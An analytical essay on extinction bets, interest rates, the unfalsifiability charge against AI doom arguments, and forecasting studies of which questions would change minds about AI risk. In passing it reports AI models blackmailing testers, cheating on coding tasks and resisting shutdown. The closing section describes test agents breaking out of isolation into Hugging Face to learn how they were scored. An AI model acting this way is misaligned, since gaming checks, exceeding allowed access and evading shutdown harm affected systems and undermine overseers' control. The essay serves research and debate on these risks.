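A bet on extinction needs no proxy because it is about the outcome people fear. Nobody could collect winnings after an extinction, so the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist can spend the money before the extinction he expects. If people are still alive on an agreed date, he pays back more than he received.

### The terms of three bets

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan 2017) announced the best-known bet of this kind. Caplan had already sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if an AI had seized every government and killed billions of people but left some people alive there. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with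 an AI that obeys them.

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who mostly favors giving to animal charities, made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation. In 2026 Colbourn also accepted Caplan's terms, taking $250 and agreeing to pay $500 in 2030.

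In all three bets, the pessimist repays double after inflation. For a bet lasting T years, this is a yearly interest rate of 2^(1/T) − 1 after inflation, so the rate depends only on how long the bet lasts.

| Bet | Length | Yearly interest above inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | About 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | Under 4 years | At least 19% |

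### What agreeing to the bet reveals

These bets have the same structure as an ordinary loan, which a lender also can't collect if humanity goes extinct. Someone who already owes money at 8% above inflation should take $100 from Caplan at 5.5% and pay off some of that debt, even if they think extinction is impossible. Caplan described his wager as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", since at higher rates he could have doubled his money without betting.

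Colbourn's rate of 21% looks more revealing, because he could have borrowed more cheaply against his cryptocurrency. That loan would have charged about 10%, or roughly 7% after inflation, assuming prices rise by 3% a year. At that rate, €10,000 would have cost him about €12,700 to repay in real terms, instead of €20,000. But he worried that the rate could rise, and he said his main motive was to show publicly how serious he was. He also thought that $10,000 would do PauseAI much more good in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027. If early money is more than twice as useful to someone as later money, the bet is worth taking at any probability of extinction.

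Colbourn needs a 50% chance of extinction to break even if money is equally useful to him at both dates and he has no cheaper way to borrow. We know he believed the chance was close to that because he gave a median date for extinction a little after January 2028, not because he took the bet.

Grilo, the optimist, revealed even less about his view by accepting the bet. He expected his investments to grow by about 5% a year after inflation, turning €10,000 into about €12,000, so he needed only a 60% chance of being repaid. Accepting showed only that he put the chance of losing his money below 40%, whereas he put the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million. He was much more likely to lose his money because Colbourn couldn't or wouldn't pay than because of extinction.

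Grilo has since discussed a better design with a reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. Grilo would pay $1,000 at the start and receive $2,000 at the end of 2034, multiplied by the growth of a global share fund. This removes the cheap loan, because the pessimist can no longer profit just by investing the money in shares. But trust is still a problem, because the reader is a stranger who might not pay. Grilo therefore assumed only a 75% chance of winning when working out terms.

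### What survival shows

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 5% a year and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. The chance of surviving five years is then 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, for the pessimist and 0.999⁵, or 99.5%, for the optimist. Survival therefore favors the optimist by a likelihood ratio of 1.29, which is a little over a third of a bit of evidence. About 14 years of survival would provide one bit, a likelihood ratio of 2.

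| Pessimist's claim | Optimist's claim | Period survived | Likelihood ratio for the optimist | Even odds move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.1% a year | 5 years | 1.29 | 56% |
| 10% within a decade | 0.1% within a decade | 10 years | 1.11 | 53% |
| 50% by a near date | 1% by that date | Until the date | 1.98 | 66% |
| 90% by a near date | 1% by that date | Until the date | 9.9 | 91% |
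| 50% by 2100, at a constant yearly risk | 1% by 2100, likewise | 5 years | 1.05 | 51% |

Bets on human extinction can test a confident prediction that it will happen soon, but they only weakly test a prediction about the whole century. If a pessimist thinks the danger will begin only in 2040, humanity's survival until 2030 is not evidence for or against that view.

Most alarming claims about AI are either not very confident or have no date. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, which is roughly the second row of the table. Buck Shlegeris gives "maybe 20%" to the broader claim that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of wars and bioweapons. If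 life goes on normally until late 2027, a bystander should shift their odds toward a rival estimate of 1% by a factor of only 1.24.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three but gives no dates. Pinker adds that 2027, the most likely year according to the "AI 2027" scenario that Alexander co-wrote, was about six weeks away. Using 2027 to test the scenario is a little unfair, because the passage Pinker quotes from it places the extinction in mid-2030, so surviving 2027 wouldn't refute it.

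Extinction within five years would be much stronger evidence for the pessimist than survival would be for the optimist, but nobody would be left to use it. With the probabilities in the first row, extinction would favor the pessimist by a ratio of about 45, or five and a half bits. Optimists will win every one of these bets that anybody lives to settle, so their record would look the same whether the true risk was 5% a year or zero.

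Survival counts a little against the pessimist, because it was less likely on the pessimist's view than on the optimist's. Some people argue that it is no evidence at all, because survivors could not have observed anything else. That seems wrong here. If all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have noticed being shot.

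### Should people who fear AI borrow and spend?

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thinks they "obviously would" if they took their own view seriously.

How much they should borrow depends on how likely and how soon they think extinction is. A yearly chance that everyone dies works roughly like a cut in a loan's interest rate, because the borrower may never have to repay. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, so a loan at 7% should look to him like a loan at 6%. Few people would reorganise their lives over that. Colbourn's estimate of roughly 50% within 3.7 years is about 17% a year, which would make a 7% loan look like free money. Caplan's argument is therefore strong against people like Colbourn, who did borrow, but weak against people like Hubinger.

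Even a confident pessimist may not be able to borrow much. Banks lend against a steady income, and Colbourn says they turned him down because he doesn't have one. Lenders usually want monthly repayments, so a borrower has to pay back much of a five-year loan before he expects the world to end. Lenders who take cryptocurrency as collateral can demand early repayment if its price falls. And a borrower who sets aside enough to repay the whole debt has no more to spend than if he had drawn on his savings instead.

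People may also have little use for the money. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening still sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. People who fear nuclear war rarely spend all their savings, and it would be odd to conclude from this that they aren't worried.

Wennerberg criticizes how safety researchers talk about extinction, not what they do with their money. He assumes they are sincere but finds it very strange that they discuss the end of humanity in such calm, clinical terms. He contrasts them with members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and whom nobody accuses of pretending. The researchers' calm may well explain why they fail to persuade people, but it has no bearing on whether they are right, since a protester can be completely sincere about something false.

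Some pessimists would rather bet on events that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers, because they could then collect their winnings in a world where money was still useful. But such bets are harder to interpret. Suppose a share that pays a dollar if the moratorium passes costs 40 cents, and a pessimist thinks money will be twice as useful in that case as it would be otherwise. He breaks even at a 25% chance that it passes, not 40%, so buying the share doesn't show that he expects the moratorium.

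### Shorting the market

Tyler Cowen challenges people who fear AI to name an investment, which seems to invite a bet against the stock market. Yglesias reports that some of them instead recommend options that pay only if share prices rise a great deal, because they expect AI to transform the economy whether or not it later kills anyone.

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if the price has fallen when he buys them back. To profit from a coming extinction, he needs other investors to panic while markets still work and he still has time to enjoy the money. If AI causes a boom first, he will go bankrupt before he is proved right. If it kills everyone without warning, share prices may never fall.

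Interest rates look like a better place to search for fear of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who think they may soon be dead have less reason to save. So do people who think they will soon be much richer. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract their money. Leaving out the effect of uncertainty, a simple version of the standard model is

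r ≈ ρ + p + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists often set γ at about 2. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would then add about 5 percentage points to interest rates, and a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add 16.

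Nothing like this has happened. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

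The market could easily be wrong about the chance of human extinction. When a share is too cheap, traders can profit by buying it, which corrects the price. But a reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, points out that nobody gets paid to discover whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. An investor who knew the answer could spend more of his own money, but even a billionaire's spending is too small next to the world's savings to move interest rates much. He could bet that rates will rise, but he would win only if millions of other savers agreed with him in time. If this argument is right, interest rates reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders.

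The newest evidence is also hard to reconcile with the simple model. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that made forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI sooner. The simple model implies that an average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if faster AI progress had led investors to expect less change from AI.

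Other explanations seem more likely. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, safe rates can fall when AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. The pattern may also depend on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, and that including them makes the overall effect hard to distinguish from zero.

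If transformative AI can push interest rates in either direction, low rates are weak evidence about what investors expect. Even if the simple model were right and the market perfectly informed, rates couldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because fear of extinction and hope of enormous wealth would both raise them.

### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who lost the bet on seven AI milestones, later founded the AI company Mechanize with Ege Erdil. Their essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will have aims very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims once it is powerful enough.

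Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about weaker systems, and say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that without such predictions, the book offers "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact".

The best evidence from Barnett and colleagues is how the book treats good and bad behaviour by AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions, and they count these as support for their theory. But they give little weight to the friendly behaviour that users see every day, because companies train the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone.

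The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model was trained to be friendly and the colleague wasn't trained to bring cookies. Friendliness is weak evidence about a model's aims if training would produce it whatever those aims were. But Barnett and colleagues are right that if some behavior counts as evidence for alien aims, its absence has to count against them. Suppose a certain test has a 60% chance of producing blackmail if AI has alien aims and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Seeing blackmail then doubles the odds of alien aims, and seeing none has to cut them by a little over 40%. Someone who counts only the blackmail can only become more confident of alien aims, however many tests end without it.

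The essay's two main complaints don't fit together very well. It calls the theory unfalsifiable, but it also argues that the theory "would most naturally predict" that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. If so, the theory made a prediction that the evidence counts against, which an unfalsifiable theory can't do. The more accurate charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their theory ever implied this, which looks like the kind of rescue that worried Popper. But it is a rescue only if they changed their account after seeing the evidence. They argue that an AI too weak to win has no reason to reveal its intentions, and someone could have drawn that conclusion before any chatbot existed.

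Another reader of the essay argued that the case for danger is logical rather than empirical, because the worst behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. An argument about the future doesn't need a precedent, but this one has premises about how training shapes a system's aims, and researchers can test those premises on existing systems.

Another reader thought that alien aims were a distraction, since a superintelligent AI with ordinary selfish human aims could be just as disastrous. The case for danger is stronger without the assumption of alien aims, but it is also harder to test, because evidence that AI behaves like a human no longer counts against it.

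A more technical reply concerns the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution selected humans for having children, yet they invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison is a poor guide to AI, because evolution acts only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. One reader answered that developers don't choose those adjustments individually. They choose a fairly simple scoring rule, and an automatic procedure makes the adjustments, which gives developers much less control than the essay implies. This disagreement is the most useful one, because the two sides should expect different results when researchers check whether a trained model has the aims its developers intended.

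Defenders of the pessimists also reply that whether a theory is testable depends on what its rival predicts. The pessimists have made many predictions that conflicted with those of people who thought human-level AI was impossible or centuries away. They have made few that would distinguish their view from that of an optimist who expects the same powerful AI but thinks it will be safe, and the optimist has made few as well.

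This is right if both views give the same probabilities to everything that happens before the end. It doesn't justify a view that gives no clear probabilities, which can still lose on an event, but never by much. Suppose an optimist gives some event a 90% chance and a pessimist says it could go either way, which we can treat as 50%. If the event happens, the result favors the optimist by 1.8 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favors the pessimist by 5 to 1.

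### Whether confident optimism can be tested

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus tells people not to worry that AI will wipe out humanity within five years. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, who had said only that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus's claim has a date and could turn out to be false, but nobody would be alive to see it proved false. If he is right, he deserves very little credit, because almost everyone he disagrees with also expects humanity to survive until 2030.

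Very low estimates are even harder to test. In the discussion of the essay, Grilo put the chance that one AI or one human will have more power than everyone else combined within ten years at below 0.001%, calling this just a guess. If someone else thinks the chance is 1% per decade, each decade without such a takeover favors Grilo's estimate by a ratio of about 1.01, so one bit of evidence would take about 690 years to accumulate. A person can reasonably believe that the risk is tiny, but the belief has to rest on arguments about how AI works and how power is distributed, just as the pessimist's does.

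Barnett and colleagues are optimistic because engineers have made other technologies safer by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them. They point out that AI models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, because they expect the method to work until an AI is strong enough to resist correction. Another well-behaved chatbot is therefore only weak evidence for the optimists' view.

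But the optimists also make a prediction that people could check before any extinction. They expect a period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect developers to notice and correct the problems during that period. If an AI in that period hid its aims from its developers and kept those aims through repeated attempts at retraining, that would be much more surprising on the optimists' view than on the pessimists'.

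## Two studies of which questions would change minds about AI risk

Bettors usually agree on a question first and argue about what the result means after the bet is settled. In two studies, staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, instead asked people in advance how far various events would change their minds about the risk of an AI catastrophe. They also asked how likely people thought the catastrophe and each of the earlier events were. From the answers, they could calculate how informative each question was before anyone knew how it would resolve.

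### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, including safety researchers, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

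The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Little of even that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them, including one who dropped from 60% to 30%, gave the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react.

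By the end, each group understood the other's main arguments well enough to list them in much the same terms as the other side used. Their disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive an AI catastrophe. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

Despite these differences, the two groups agreed on some long-term forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

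Opponents sometimes keep their views after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried such collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### What a question is worth

Both studies score questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to move their forecast of the outcome that matters. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If someone's forecast moves from p to q, the divergence in bits is

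D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

value of information = c × D(risk if yes, risk now) + (1 − c) × D(risk if no, risk now)

where c is the chance of a yes.

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of seeing a warning sign at 20%. They would put the risk at 30% if the sign appeared and 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%.

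| Answer | Chance | Risk afterwards | Divergence from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 20% | 30% | 0.222 bits |
| It does not appear | 80% | 5% | 0.024 bits |

The value of information is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or about 0.064 bits.

To judge whether that is a lot, McCaslin and colleagues compare it with the value of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That value is the entropy of the forecast, a measure of how uncertain the person is. For a 10% forecast, the entropy is 0.469 bits. The warning sign's value is 0.064 bits, so it would remove 13.6% of the person's uncertainty on average.

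If the same sign had only a 1% chance of appearing but would still raise the estimated risk to 30%, it would score about 0.5%. A question about an alarming event can therefore be a poor one if the event almost certainly won't happen.

Percentages also make it easier to compare people with very different starting forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could gain 0.81 bits from a perfect question, but someone at 0.1% could gain only 0.011 bits, because the answer would almost certainly be the one they already expected.

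Value of discrimination applies the same idea to two people. Their disagreement is what each would gain, in these units, by adopting the other's forecast if the other was right. The value of discrimination is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer. It is positive if the answer should bring them closer together and negative if it should push them apart. Dividing it by their current disagreement gives the share of that disagreement that learning the answer should remove.

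### Which questions mattered to each group

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for longer forecasts of about an hour. The table gives median answers for some of the questions that resolve by 2030. (The medians come from different people, so the risks after a yes and a no needn't average out to the starting forecast.)

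| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Risk if yes / if no, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / if no, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
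| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's extinction estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

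Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The question about alignment researchers scored 2.43% of the maximum for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics. The question about superforecasters' extinction estimates scored 1.15% for the sceptics and 0.43% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere deference, because if people you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something surprising. That is reasonable, but a bet on such a question would not show what had persuaded these people.

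Apart from this, the groups' five best questions had nothing in common. The concerned group cared about war, progress on alignment and whether AI had developed dangerous abilities. The sceptics cared about lethal technology, because many of them thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. They would also pay attention if an AI swung an election by itself or if developers had to shut an AI down for seeking power. Theoretical arguments had not changed their minds much, but they said demonstrations would.

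Questions on many popular topics scored zero or close to it. The question on US growth scored zero for the median member of each group, as did one on whether AI would write published review articles and hit apps. Participants mostly saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s. Questions on whether AI would master coding or solve novel mathematics problems scored zero for the median sceptic and less than 0.5% for the concerned group.

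A question about explosive economic growth, defined as more than 15% in a single year before 2070, scored 8.93% for the concerned group, higher than any other question. But it scored only 0.02% for the sceptics, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would widen the gap between the groups. It was also unclear whether such growth should raise or lower concern. One concerned participant said that surviving such a year would be reassuring, because very powerful AI would then exist without having killed everyone.

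The US growth question shows that a question can discriminate between two groups without being a crux. The concerned group thought 4% growth was two and a half times as likely as the sceptics did, so the result would be some evidence of which group had forecast the economy better. But both groups had said in advance that it wouldn't change their minds about catastrophe.

### The question that would close 5% of the gap

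The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. In 49 of the 121 pairs, one of two nearly identical versions of this question would do the most to reduce disagreement.

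The pair in the middle of the ranking had the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A compromise between the two forecasts gives the finding a 22% chance. At that probability, answering the question would remove 5.35% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point of a gap of almost 23.

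The gap between Yael and Blake would grow if the testers found the abilities, because Yael's worry would rise a lot and Blake's hardly at all. It would shrink if the testers found nothing, because Yael would become less worried.

The expected drop also depends on who is right about the testers. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because nobody with consistent beliefs can expect to become less worried on average. If Blake's 15% is correct, the average gap falls to about 20.9 points. A question can narrow a gap in this way only if at least one person is wrong about how likely the event is.

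That helps explain why no question did better. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a nearly perfect question, which asks whether AI will transform economic growth by 2030. Two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob, disagree about the answer. Alice thinks it's almost impossible and Bob gives it almost a 50% chance, but they agree that catastrophe is very likely if it happens and very unlikely if it doesn't, so the answer would settle nearly all of their dispute. The real participants disagreed about what events would mean as well as whether they would happen, and much of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

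Other questions could widen the disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion and wouldn't change that estimate either way. Both expected the researchers not to halve their estimates, so the most likely result was a wider gap.

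### Questions from interviews, and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

McCaslin and colleagues tried to get better questions by interviewing 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, usually for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening in the next several years and would raise that probability a lot. They did the same for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how each event would change the forecast.

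Staff turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise terms. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, gave snap judgments on them and then forecast a selection more carefully. They also forecast ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

| Question | Deadline | Origin | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and experts think the response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
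| AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2029 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI reads a novel | 2030 | Platforms | 0.05% |

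Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is unsurprising, because people who write questions for forecasting platforms mostly aren't looking for signs of extinction. They may want to know who will win an election, or when AI will make a good film (a question that scored 0.00%). A question's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how informative it is about AI risk.

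In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the best-known bets on AI. He bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some humans and try to tell which is which. The superforecasters gave this a 43% chance on average, and a group of concerned experts who also took part gave it 57%. Whichever man wins, the result will favor one group's forecast by a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, so the bet is only a modest test of which group better understands AI progress.

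The question hardly tests whether AI is dangerous, because a machine that can imitate a person might be dangerous or harmless. Both groups had also largely allowed for such machines already. A pass would raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by about a tenth on average and lower the experts' by about a fifth. The question scored 0.27% of the maximum for the superforecasters and 0.15% for the experts.

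The revenue question was much more informative, a partial exception to the finding that we learn little from economic questions. If revenue kept doubling for several years, that would suggest AI was both powerful and widely used.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned the direction of some of the updates. The experts thought that if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, extinction would be about twice as likely as it would be otherwise. The reader pointed out that such a shock might make everyone safer by frightening governments into acting. The event would mean that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but the reaction to it might reduce the danger. A conditional forecast combines the two effects, so people can give opposite answers without disagreeing about how dangerous the AI itself is. Some concerned participants in the earlier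 study said they would be less worried if METR found dangerous abilities, because the finding would mean that testing worked.

Several warning signs together would matter far more than any one of them. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions. If all four bad events happened, they would multiply their average risk estimate by 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none happened, they would cut the estimate to about a third of its original value.

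### How far to trust the scores

The scores come from very few people, so one person can greatly raise a question's average. The question about voting, travel and money averaged 3.55% because one of the eight superforecasters had a score of 25%. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise their risk estimate a hundredfold if it did. Without this person, the average drops to about 0.5%. One person's strong opinion also raised the top question's score, which was 6.34%.

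No difference between two individual questions from the interviews was statistically significant, so their exact ranking deserves little weight. The ninefold average advantage was significant (p = 0.025) and is the sounder result, though it comes from eight forecasters who all began as sceptics.

Many of the forecasts were also hasty. The concerned group's median chance of a yes on the METR question was 40% when they spent ten minutes on it, but 25% when they spent an hour on nearly the same question. Some terms were hard to interpret. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong thought one criterion was much harder than the others, since "by human standards it'd require a team of engineers".

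Very small probabilities make this worse. A sceptic who moves from 0.10% to 0.12% has raised their estimate by a fifth, but few people can tell those two levels of confidence apart. One sceptic's estimate was a million times lower than another's, and nobody has a record of forecasts that could show which was more accurate.

A single probability also doesn't show how little someone knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* with a die that has a star on one side and possible stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET argues that AI risk is more like this die than an ordinary one, and recommends methods that keep the lower and upper bounds separate. Neither study did this, so a 0.1% forecast from someone confident in the evidence looks the same as a 0.1% forecast from someone who is guessing.

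### How the early forecasts fared

The 2023 debate was a follow-up to a larger 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts.

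| What AI achieved | Chance, superforecasters | Chance, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results suggest that the experts understood AI progress better. If the results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favor, or six bits, but they aren't independent, because anyone who expected slow progress would have missed all four.

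The superforecasters earned their good records mainly on other subjects, and their AI forecasts from the year before the 2023 debate turned out worse than the experts'. This weakens one argument for siding with the sceptics. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the debate wrote that if a complicated argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign against it.

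This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-run risk.

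That result leaves largely open whether accuracy is related to views on risk, because the people scored were about equally accurate. The scores also mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from them whether people who were right about AI in particular tended to be more worried about it.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

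The institute has since started a panel of experts who forecast AI repeatedly. An early mistake in reporting the panel's forecasts is a warning to anyone who settles questions by asking a panel. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that the institute had presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone could be certain that most of the panel will choose a slower scenario and still expect 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out.

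### Warning signs in 2026

Several events in 2026 resemble the dangerous behaviour in these questions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from each other. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

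This nearly meets the conditions of the METR question. The agents coordinated and got into systems they weren't supposed to touch, but METR or a similar group would also have to conclude that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's models and still thought the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

One of the interview questions is closer to resolving yes. The question is whether developers will have to disable or destroy an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power. The listed power-seeking behaviours include hacking, so the break-in appears to qualify. The answer then depends on whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the AI, or whether the developer has to withdraw the model itself.

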